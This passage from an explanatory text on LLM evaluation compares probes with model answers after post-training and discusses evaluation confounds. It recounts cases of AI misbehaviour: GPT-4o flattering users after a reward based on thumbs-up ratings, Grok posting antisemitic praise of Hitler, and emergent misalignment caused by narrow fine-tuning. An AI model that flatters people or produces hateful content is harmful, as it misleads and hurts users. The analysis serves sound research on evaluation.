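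2. Train a probe. For each text, record the activations at a chosen layer and position, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the class from them. Then test it on other texts. Laubrock always kept a human text and the AI texts derived from it on the same side of this division, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a topic.
3. Score the model's own answers on the same texts. Laubrock subtracted the log-probability of "Mensch" (human) from that of "KI" (AI), and averaged over both orders of the two options.
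4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on checkpoints before and after post-training, with an identical prompt. Putting the post-trained model's question in a chat format would change the conditions along with the weights.
5. Exchange parts between the checkpoints to find where in the network the change is.

Sensitivity, d′, measures the probe and the answers on the same scale. Laubrock computed it from the AUC, with AI texts as the signal. A d′ of zero means chance performance, and a negative d′ means the model ranks the texts the wrong way round.

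### Probes and answers on the same texts

The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words each, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Students wrote the human chat messages for the study and never published them, so they cannot have been in any model's training data.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
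| Probes, median | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Answers of the six base models | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −0.12 to 1.64 |
| Answers after post-training | −0.81 to 0.28 | −1.01 to 0.07 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The probes separated the classes well (3.73 is the highest value possible for the textbook summaries), but most of the answers were near or below chance. The lowest value, −1.01, belongs to the post-trained Qwen3 8B. In pairs of one AI text and one human text from the newspaper set, its preference for "AI" was stronger on the AI text only 24% of the time. A general bias against answering "AI" couldn't cause this, because it would lower the preference equally for both texts.

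The reversed ranking is in the probabilities behind the model's answers, so a user would rarely notice it. In 23 of the 36 combinations of model and corpus, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

The models' error on the chat messages probably comes from applying one idea of AI style to every kind of text. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and low readability in these messages as signs of an AI, but the students used more long words and adjectives than the AI did. The signs of AI authorship also differ between kinds of text. When Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper segments and applied them to the chat messages, the Gemma and Qwen probes also ranked the students' messages as more AI-like than the AI's.

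Larger models may do better. In a pilot test of the two models that had written the AI chat messages, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. But their confidence ratings mostly ranked the messages in the right order, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.73 for GPT-5.4 and 0.69 to 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6.

### The change after post-training

Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons on the identical prompt. The mean change over the six models was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). For a model that starts at chance, a drop of 0.34 would lower the share of pairs it ranks correctly from 50% to about 40%.

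The average comes from only six models, and individual results varied with the wording. Laubrock repeated the test with a paraphrased prompt and with the question before the text. The mean change across the three prompts was −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop with all three prompts. With the question first, two of the six models improved, and the mean change of −0.30 was no longer significant.

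For three of the base models, the developers released checkpoints after each stage of post-training. Most of the decline happened during supervised fine-tuning, the stage that trains the model on example dialogues. On the textbook summaries, Apertus 1.5 8B fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at this stage and then stayed near zero. OLMo 2 7B fell from −0.12 to −0.50 and hardly changed afterwards.

Correctly labelled examples in the prompt helped, but they didn't close the gap. For Gemma 3 4B on the chat messages, 16 examples raised the base model's score from −0.21 to 0.48 and the post-trained model's from −0.72 to −0.27. The training-time contribution is −0.51 without examples and −0.75 with them. The interaction, −0.24, is within sampling error. Some of the models' difficulty evidently came from not knowing which features go with which label, since examples helped, but that doesn't explain why post-training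 lowered the scores.

### How the models used a stated base rate

Laubrock also added a sentence to the prompt giving the share of AI texts in the study. If a model treats this share as its prior, raising it from 20% to 80% should increase the log-odds of "AI" by the same amount for every text:

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The base models' log-odds moved by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, the log-odds of five of the six models moved by 3.67 to 10.93, and the shift varied a lot between texts. Gemma 3 4B's shift grew from 0.18 to 10.65. A shift of 10.65 multiplies the odds of "AI" by about 42,000, whereas an ideal observer would multiply them by 16. OLMo 3 Think's shift hardly changed, going from 1.17 to 1.21.

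Part of this increase is a change of scale, because the models' log-odds also varied more between texts of the same class after post-training (standard deviation 0.61 to 2.89, up from 0.21 to 0.53). Dividing each shift by this spread gives 0.9 to 3.3 for the base models and 2.0 to 5.3 for the post-trained ones. By this measure, the relative weight of the base rate still rose in five models, but by much less than the raw shifts did. In OLMo 2, this rise disappeared when the sentence gave the share of human texts first.

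### Exchanging layers and activations

A transformer computes a vector of activations at every token position in every layer. Each position can use information from earlier positions but not later ones, and the answer comes from the last position. When a prompt gives a text and then asks about it, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text.

Model stitching combines the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another and passes the activations across the join unchanged. This is feasible because both checkpoints descend from the same pretrained weights. Laubrock's results for Apertus on the textbook summaries, with the join after layer 8 of 32, form a two-by-two comparison:

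| Sensitivity (d′) | Upper layers from the base model | Upper layers from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lower layers from the base model | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Lower layers from the fine-tuned model | −0.50 | −0.04 |

The lower layers account for the decline in sensitivity. Replacing them with fine-tuned ones lowers sensitivity by 0.93 or 0.63, depending on the upper layers, while replacing the upper layers raises it by 0.16 or 0.46. This suggests that fine-tuning changed more than the final stages of processing. In OLMo 2, the first 6 fine-tuned layers were enough to produce almost the whole decline. On the chat messages, replacing early layers with base ones undid most or all of the effect of fine-tuning in both models, but replacing the same number with fine-tuned ones didn't reproduce it.

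Activation patching exchanges activations and leaves each model's weights alone. The experimenter runs one checkpoint (the donor) on a prompt and stores its activations after some layer. The other checkpoint (the recipient) then processes the same prompt, but with the donor's activations copied in at chosen positions. The effect can be written as a share of the difference between the two models:

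share transferred = (patched recipient − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

Patching every position at one layer has the same effect as stitching there, so the two methods are not independent tests.

At layer 16, copying activations between the base and fine-tuned models at the text's tokens changed almost nothing. The Apertus base model's sensitivity stayed at 0.43 when it received the fine-tuned model's activations for the text, but fell to −0.42 when it received those for the question and answer cue. Copying the base model's activations for the question and answer cue into the fine-tuned model raised its sensitivity from −0.04 to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

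The two models differed in the lower layers. In OLMo 2, the text activations had no effect at any layer. In Apertus, they accounted for 22–46% of the difference at layers 2 to 12 in one direction and 30–64% at layers 4 to 12 in the other. From layer 14 upwards, they accounted for none of it in either direction.

The text's activations may still matter despite the layer-16 result. By layer 16, the later positions already contain information from the text, so patching them copies that information too. The result therefore shows where the difference between the checkpoints is at that depth, but not which computation produced it. Exchanging the text's activations at every layer up to a given depth would help separate the two, but Laubrock hasn't done this.

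### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect on a second judgement, whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. The test used 748 pairs of true and false statements from a public dataset, for which the highest possible d′ is 4.54. The probes scored at least 4.31 in every model, both before and after post-training.

| Sensitivity of the answers (d′) | Base model | After post-training |
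|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

(The Gemma base models gave "True" and "False" only about a fifth to a third of their total probability, so their figures are less certain.)

Post-training corrected the answers in the four models that needed it. A probe trained on simple statements without "not" may help explain the original errors. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it ranked false negated statements above true ones. The probe apparently responded to whether the city and country belong together and ignored the negation. The models may have answered on the same basis, though Laubrock didn't check this statement by statement. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

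Post-training made little difference for ordinary statements about diverse facts. For these statements, the OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d′ of 1.79 and the probe had a d′ of 2.15, so the activations held little information that the answers didn't already reflect.

The repair also came from a different part of the network, mainly layers 9 to 16. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement alone into the base model at layer 12 raised d′ from 0.34 to 2.59. The fine-tuned model scored 3.09 on the same 100 pairs, so copying transferred 82% of the improvement (2.25 of 2.75). The highest shares in the other three models were 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. From about the middle of the network, the positions after the statement carried the repair in all four models.

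### Two thousand labelled examples

The results may be opposite because fine-tuning trained the model to make one judgement but not the other. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether a text was human or AI-written. But a keyword search can miss requests, and something other than the true-or-false examples may have improved the answers.

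To test the idea, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of those conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgements of German news texts. Depending on the version, the labels were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that marked the more formal texts as AI. One control version had no added judgements, and another had the same texts with a question about their topic. The figures are averages over three training runs.

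| Added judgements | New news texts | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Formality stereotype | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Topic question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on three kinds of text but made them worse than chance on the chat messages. Probes trained on the chat messages scored 1.42 in the base model and 1.32 after this training, so the model's information about them had hardly changed. The model seems to have learned to look for signs of AI-written news, which are misleading in chat messages.

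Laubrock checked this explanation with a probe trained on the original base model's activations for news texts. The probe's scores for the 300 chat messages correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers that used only words or letter sequences from the same news texts gave lower correlations, 0.32 and 0.43. The answers of the models trained on correct labels therefore followed something in the base model's activations more closely than surface wording.

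The experiment shows that a small amount of training data can determine whether a readout is right or wrong. It doesn't explain the decline in the official OLMo 2 model, because fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone didn't reproduce that decline. The conversations are about 2% of the official data, and Laubrock trained small added matrices, whereas the developers updated all the weights.

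### How much of the representation stayed intact

Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changed how the models read out what they represent. The best evidence is that a probe trained on one checkpoint usually worked on the other when it was trained and tested on activations from the text itself, with an average loss in d′ of at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last position, where the answer forms, the loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

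The small loss at the text positions is less informative for two of the three corpora. On the textbook summaries, 89% of the probe scores were already at their maximum, and on the newspaper segments 67% were, so a moderate change in the representation might not have shown up. The chat messages are more informative, and the largest loss on them in any model was 0.16.

Several results don't fit the claim. In Apertus, the text's activations accounted for part of the authorship decline. For negation in OLMo 2, the statement's activations accounted for most of the improvement, and the base model's upper layers could already use them correctly. Laubrock repeated this test with the statement before the question, so that the statement's activations couldn't depend on the task. They still accounted for 75% of the improvement at layer 12. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated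 statement. In Gemma 3 4B, replacing the post-trained model's statement activations with those from the base model lowered d′ from 3.42 to 0.09.

So the claim holds well for authorship in OLMo 2, partly for authorship in Apertus, and poorly for negation in OLMo 2. It also depends on which activations count as the representation. Activations at the question and the last position represent the text too, and counting only those at the text's own tokens classifies more of the change as readout. Even at the last position, probes trained and tested on the same model did worse after post-training in four of the six models on at least one corpus. In those cases, some of the information had become harder to extract, at least with a linear probe.

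### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an influential earlier form of the idea that post-training leaves a model's knowledge unchanged. Their superficial alignment hypothesis, presented in *LIMA*, is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, and asked crowd workers to compare its answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. The workers rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

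GPT-4 and DaVinci003 also differ from LIMA in their pretraining, so those comparisons don't isolate post-training. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is fairer because Zhou and colleagues trained it from the same base model, using 52,000 examples. The workers tended to prefer LIMA. That supports the view that a few good examples can teach a model to respond well, but the number of examples doesn't measure how much they change the model. Training on Laubrock's 1,994 judgements took the model from near chance to almost perfect on one kind of text and below chance on another.

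Later critics tested stronger versions of the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) found that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more fine-tuning data. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) counted knowledge as superficial if retraining only the output layer could bring it out, and found that such knowledge was not enough for mathematical reasoning.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the disagreement comes from vague terms. They propose to measure the complexity of a task T at a score δ, given a model with weights θ:

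C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

P is a computer program whose length is measured in bits. It may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. Under the hypothesis, a short program with access to a pretrained model is enough for many difficult tasks. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so each program found gives only an upper limit on it.

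A program of only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the base version of Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the pretrained SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its maximum of 58.4%. After post-training it reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say this gives a precise sense in which post-training brings out what pretraining has made possible. However, the developers had included GSM8K training problems in the post-training data, which may account for part of the effect.

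A short program can still change behaviour a lot. When the statement came before the question, the Apertus base model's answers to negated statements had a d′ of −2.13. Reversing the sign of its log-odds would take a few bytes of code and give +2.13. A low bit count therefore means that the model already contained most of the information, but it is a poor guide to how much the change matters to a user.

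Evidence from models' internal activations is also mixed. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used pairs of true and false statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activations from the true statement into the false one, one position and layer at a time, and mapped where this pushed the answer towards "TRUE". For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps for the base and post-trained models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets.

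These correlations probably overstate the similarity. Du and colleagues set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero, which removes small differences. The statements also differ only in the subject, so copying the subject's activations in the earliest layers is nearly the same as changing the input, which should affect the output of any model that can do the task.

When they transferred activations between models, the base model's activations almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the post-trained model's activations often failed in the base model. This suggests that post-training kept the old representations usable and added new ones that the base model couldn't use. They also found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false statements was similar before and after post-training, while the direction associated with refusing requests was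 different.

Minder and Dumas (2025), in *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders*, looked for new concepts more directly. A crosscoder is a dictionary of concepts learned from the activations of two models. Each concept has one vector for the base model and one for the chat model, and a base vector of length zero is supposed to mean that the concept is new. In Gemma 2 2B, a check found traces in the base model of most of the concepts that the standard method labelled as new. The standard method penalises long vectors during training, which can shrink a weak but real base vector to zero. A version without that penalty still found concepts specific to the chat model, including false information, personal questions and several reasons for refusal.

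The hypothesis is therefore too strong if taken literally. Pretraining supplies most of the information that these tasks need, but post-training can add representations and change existing ones. Besides changing format, post-training can make the same judgement much more or much less accurate.

### Objections and controls

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Laubrock's baselines show how easily this could happen. On the chat messages, a classifier that counted words reached a d′ of 1.73, and a probe on the average of the input embeddings, the vectors that stand for the words before any layer has processed them, reached 1.48. The median for probes deep inside the models was 1.35, so finding the information there is no evidence that the model computed it.

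The reply rests the claim on stitching and patching, which change the computation and measure the effect on the answer without a probe. They show that certain layers and positions affect the answer. But patching copies everything at a position, so it can't show that the answer depends on authorship information in particular. Laubrock also shifted activations along the direction that separates human from AI texts, but at the position that produces the answer. The result mostly restated the difference already visible in the answers, as Laubrock acknowledges.

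A second worry is that the probe learns the task from its own training labels, so its success reflects the probe rather than the model. Laubrock retrained the probes with shuffled labels, and their performance on held-out texts fell to chance. This rules out memorised texts or a leak between training and test data as the explanation. The probe could still have learned the judgement from ordinary word patterns, as the word-counting classifier evidently did. Testing probes on a different set of items is more demanding, and the results were mixed. The news probes failed on the chat messages, and the probes trained on simple statements handled negation correctly only after fine-tuning.

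Stitched models may also behave abnormally, because training never prepared the upper layers for the activations they receive. The stitched Apertus model with a d′ of −0.50 did worse than both of its source models, and the one with a d′ of 0.59 did better than both. Laubrock checked that the stitched models still predicted ordinary text well, and also tested stitching of the same checkpoints on the statements about diverse facts, where fine-tuning had hardly affected judgements. Only 1 of 28 stitched models scored reliably above or below both of its source models on these statements, compared with 10 of 36 on the textbook summaries. Stitching therefore doesn't damage judgements in general. But the models were far above chance on the factual statements and near chance on the textbook summaries, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. The study lacks a control for this difference,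 which would be a near-chance judgement that fine-tuning left unchanged.

Other researchers can't repeat the authorship analyses on the original texts. The newspaper segments are confidential, copyright covers the textbook summaries, and the students haven't yet been asked to agree to publication. Laubrock released the code, but not the models' scores for individual texts. The negated statements are public, and a single script reruns the main analyses on them, so others can check the method and the finding that answers can fall short of what a model represents. Confirming the drop of 0.34 would take a new collection of human and AI texts that the models haven't seen.

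## Checking a split for confounds

Laubrock asked each model the same question in the same words before and after post-training, so any difference in the answers had to come from the weights. Many comparisons lack that control. One model may have been trained more on that kind of test, or the wording, the scoring or a hidden instruction may have changed along with the weights. A second difference that could produce the same result is a confound. A small extra experiment can often expose one.

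### Practice at the kind of test

A model that gains ten points on a multiple-choice test may know more or may just be better at answering multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call the second possibility training on the test task. Developers can cause it without showing the model the test's own questions, by mixing instructions and answers into the pretraining data or by choosing the data mixture that does best on benchmarks.

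They compared 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K and fitted

A = α·max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the accuracy of guessing, and cₑ is the compute at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices, and 0 for older models. θ is therefore the newer models' average advantage at equal compute, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

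To correct for this, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice questions before each test. The models trained on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests before MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test and was no longer significant, mostly because the older models improved so much.

Scores still rose steadily with pretraining compute after this much fine-tuning, so it had not hidden real differences by making the models alike. The researchers also tested the method on models whose training they knew, by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task data. The copies then scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. When originals and copies both received the adjustment, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

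Changing the question format shows that the practice had taught newer models to answer lettered multiple-choice questions. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the text of each answer, and newer models had no significant lead under this scoring. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. On MMLU, the reverse change, from letters to answer text, cut the lead to less than one point. Memorising MMLU questions would not explain why the lead on ARC and HellaSwag depends on the format.

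A small model can also score poorly because it lacks practice with a task rather than knowledge. Among the older models, the compute needed to beat guessing on MMLU fell about 23-fold after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses a similar effect to predict the scale at which models will succeed with a few examples in the prompt. It does this by fine-tuning models that still score at chance.

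Unlike the original score, the adjusted score measures performance after the models have had the same preparation. For someone who will use the models as they are, the 7 points are a real difference that training contributed, though it would be a mistake to call them a difference in knowledge. The adjustment also requires permission to fine-tune the models, and there is no reason to expect it to remove an advantage from memorised test questions.

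Memorised questions need a separate check. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Checking for similar meaning is necessary because paraphrased questions can get past string matching, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Analysts who can't see the training data can write new questions of the same kind. For example, a base model might score 50% on both old and new questions, while the trained model scores 70% on the old ones and 58% on the new ones. The base model's equal scores suggest that the two sets are equally hard, so 12 of the 20 points gained on the old questions probably depend on something specific to them.

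### Models that differ in more than the stated step

Suppose a base model scores 50%. Its developer trains it on reasoning written by a stronger model (distillation), which raises the score to 62%, and then applies reinforcement learning, which raises it to 70%. If the developer doesn't mention the distillation, an outsider will credit reinforcement learning with all 20 points, although it added only 8 after distillation. Ord's estimate had a milder form of this problem, since he had to assume which model Anthropic had started from.

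An update can also combine several changes even when the model keeps its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT often merged many small adjustments that the company had tested separately. Comparing the model before and after such an update measures the combined effect of the changes, including any interactions among them.

Some undisclosed differences between a base model and its trained version can be detected. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems shouldn't teach a model the result of an election held after the base model's data ended, so if the trained model reliably gives the result without searching for it, it has had other training too. A different tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, also suggests an undisclosed difference. A pair can pass both tests and still differ in undisclosed ways,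 so it is safest to use models with documented training or to do the last training step oneself.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, the bad behaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause in unrelated situations. It applies one fine-tuning and evaluation procedure to eight open-weight models and thirteen datasets. Any difference between a model and its fine-tuned version then comes from the fine-tuning, but differences among the eight starting models could come from anything that varies between them. Fine-tuning another copy of a model on harmless data would show how much of the change any fine-tuning causes.

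The same paper requires evidence that a change is more than a loss of capability, because a damaged model may give incoherent answers that a careless grader counts as malicious. The paper also shows fine-tuned models that have the same overall rate of misaligned answers but misbehave in different ways, so equal rates don't mean that training made the same change.

### Format, settings and marking

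The scoring program alone can create an apparent gain in knowledge. Suppose a base model and its post-trained version can each correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions, but the program accepts only a letter from A to D. The base model often writes out the answer instead, so it scores lower than the post-trained model, which nearly always gives a letter.

| | Knows the answer | Gives a letter | Score if the two are unrelated |
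|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Post-trained model | 60% | 98% | 59% |

Post-training added no knowledge, although it raised the score by 17 points. The score rose because 2% of responses were unreadable after post-training, compared with 30% before. Counting each model's unreadable responses reveals this confound.

Leaving those responses out can still understate the base model's accuracy. If the model tends to write out its answers to the questions it is most likely to get right, 240 of its 300 unreadable responses might be correct. Only 360 of the 700 readable ones would then be correct, or 51%, compared with 60% of all 1,000. Reading the rejected responses by hand would recover the 240 correct answers. Comparing the probabilities of the four answers avoids the reading program, although it measures something slightly different.

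In Guiomar and colleagues' button task, people used an interface that allowed only valid choices, but language models could name an unavailable button. Models made fewer of these errors at high reasoning effort, which might have explained part of their improvement. When the researchers excluded games with invalid button presses, high effort still reduced the loss from using evidence by 10.4 points and the loss from gathering it by 3.9, close to the figures for all games. Most of the benefit of reasoning therefore did not come from avoiding invalid presses.

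A chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's, can also differ between the two models, as it did in Chen and Jumelet's grammar tests. Running both models with and without the template shows how much of the gap depends on it.

Default settings can change while the analyst's code stays the same. If a provider lowered the default temperature between two versions, the second might give its most likely answer more often and look better even though its weights were the same. Analysts can prevent this by setting the temperature themselves, where the interface allows it.

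Reasoning can also confound a split, because a model may reason when the analyst believes it isn't, or write its working into the visible answer. An analyst can usually detect both from token counts. Zhang and colleagues kept the prompt constant when they switched a model's thinking on and off, which isolates the effect of thinking in any model that can run both ways. But they also paired GPT-4o-mini with o3-mini, which have different weights, so differences between those two may also come from training.

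Finally, the marker may treat the two models differently. Let t be the true accuracy, m the share of correct answers that the marker rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The observed accuracy is

t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

so t = (observed accuracy − f)/(1 − m − f). Suppose both models are right 60% of the time and the marker never accepts a wrong answer. If it rejects 20% of the base model's correct answers because they are terse, and 5% of the trained model's, the observed scores are 48% and 57%. The formula returns 60% for both.

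Someone has to mark a random sample of answers by hand to estimate m and f, preferably without knowing which model wrote each one. The sample must cover every cell of the comparison, because a single overall error rate would hide differences between cells. Any sampling error carries over into the correction. For example, an estimate of m = 20% from 200 correct answers has a standard error of nearly 3 points, which adds about 2 points of uncertainty to the base model's corrected accuracy.

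### Hidden instructions and misleading fixes

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

At first, the prompt seemed to be the cause. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin, who said the model had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and that OpenAI had found an "antidote". Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, published both versions of the prompt, which someone else had extracted. The old one told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "sycophantic flattery".

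But Willison later added that OpenAI had ruled out the "vibe" phrase as the cause, and that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt was a temporary measure while OpenAI returned to the old model. In a fuller account, OpenAI attributed the problem to training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

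Invented rates of flattering answers show why the successful fix was misleading:

| | Original prompt | Prompt that forbids flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier weights | 10% | 3% |
| Updated weights | 40% | 14% |

With the updated weights, the new prompt lowers the rate from 40% to 14%. But the rate had risen from 10% to 40% under the original prompt, so the whole 30-point rise came from the weights. In log-odds, the new prompt subtracts about 1.4 in either row, whatever raised the rate. Testing whether an old instruction caused the behaviour requires removing that instruction and changing nothing else. OpenAI instead added an instruction against flattery, which could have worked even if the old prompt wasn't at fault. Its account gives no rates for the four combinations, so outsiders can't calculate the real contributions.

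The instructions themselves do seem to have been responsible in the case of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update the previous night had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. The company ran ablations, which remove parts of a system to see what changes, and identified three lines. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend politically correct people, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

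Removing the suspected lines gives better evidence than adding a counter-instruction, but xAI's statement gave no rates and outsiders could not repeat the experiment. Willison pointed out that the prompts xAI published had never included the line about political correctness. He had first suspected two lines in the public prompt, one of them an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. This was reasonable, because xAI had added those lines just before the posts, as PolitiFact reported.

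The same gap affects attempts to reproduce a model's past behaviour. According to The Decoder, the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its developer interface, using published system prompts from different dates. This is a good way to measure what those prompts contribute while the weights stay the same. It can't reproduce the effects of instructions that xAI never published, or answers from weights that the interface no longer offers.

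Willison also quotes Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt could explain the posts because a small change of prompt doesn't make other companies' models produce Nazi content. xAI's ablations suggest that Grok wouldn't have written the posts without the three lines, but they don't answer Bicking's objection, because other weights might have produced nothing similar with the same lines. In that case, much of the effect is an interaction between the prompt and the weights, and measuring it would require giving the lines to other models or to an earlier version of Grok.

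A week later, xAI changed the prompt to address two further problems. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's. The company added instructions to distrust outside sources about Grok's identity and to form views independently. The first problem came from a search result and the second, by xAI's account, from the model's reasoning about who had made it. Both were addressed through the prompt, although neither explanation traces the problem to a line in it.

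### A habit that spread beyond its prompt

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case where the prompt had a large effect but training was still the main explanation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. When the company investigated a later rise, it found that the user-selectable "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

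The quoted parts of the Nerdy system prompt ask for playful language but don't mention goblins, though that figure might suggest that the prompt was the cause. OpenAI then found that the reward it had used to train the personality favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only with it.

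The proportional rise is easy to miss in percentage points. If training raises the rate from 1% to 4% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it, both rates quadruple, but the first rises by 3 points and the second by 0.03. An analyst who looked only at points would think training had changed little outside the Nerdy personality.

The habit also persisted without the prompt. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples of this in its supervised fine-tuning data, which it explains can include text that models wrote during reinforcement learning. A reward given to one model can therefore affect the next model's training examples. OpenAI also added an instruction against goblins to its coding tool, Codex. Users can remove the instruction with a published command, so anyone with the tool can measure its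 effect.

OpenAI's explanation is convincing because several kinds of evidence support it, including the reward scores and the rise in goblins without the prompt. But it is still the company's own account, and OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappear.

### A wrong model of behaviour

Even if the comparison is sound, the fitted formula may be wrong. The table lists four ways to test a formula and a fifth that uses a comparison with no real difference.

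| Check | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter recovery | Parameters that the data can't separate, too little data, errors in the code | A formula that doesn't describe the real model |
| Held-out prediction | Overfitting, failure under new conditions | Wrong names for the parameters |
| Comparison with rival formulas | A missing process, if one of the rivals includes it | A process that none of the rivals includes |
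| Models with known training | Changes assigned to the wrong parameter | Differences between the test models and the real one |
| The same model measured twice | Drift in the service, marking errors that vary between runs, underestimated noise | Any error that affects both measurements equally |

Parameter recovery fits a formula to simulated data with known parameters. The simulations should use the planned number of responses and cover the plausible range of parameter values. For the curve describing the effect of examples in the prompt, different pairs of γ and α fit almost equally well, so the fitted γ would probably vary widely between simulations while the crossover hardly changed. The analyst could then report the crossover with confidence and leave γ out.

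Recovery can't show that the formula is right, because the simulated data come from the formula. A better test is to simulate responses from the fitted parameters and compare them with real ones. Guiomar and colleagues did this with whole games. When GPT-5 named a button after 15 rounds, that button had an average probability, given the evidence GPT-5 had gathered, of 52% at low reasoning effort and 80% at high effort. A formula that matched the overall success rate but not this difference would miss part of how reasoning helps.

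In held-out prediction, the data left out determine what the test can show. Predicting further responses to the same prompts mostly tests whether the formula has fitted noise. To test the claim that longer reasoning only makes choices more consistent, the analyst should leave out all the responses from one reasoning budget and predict the choices made at that budget.

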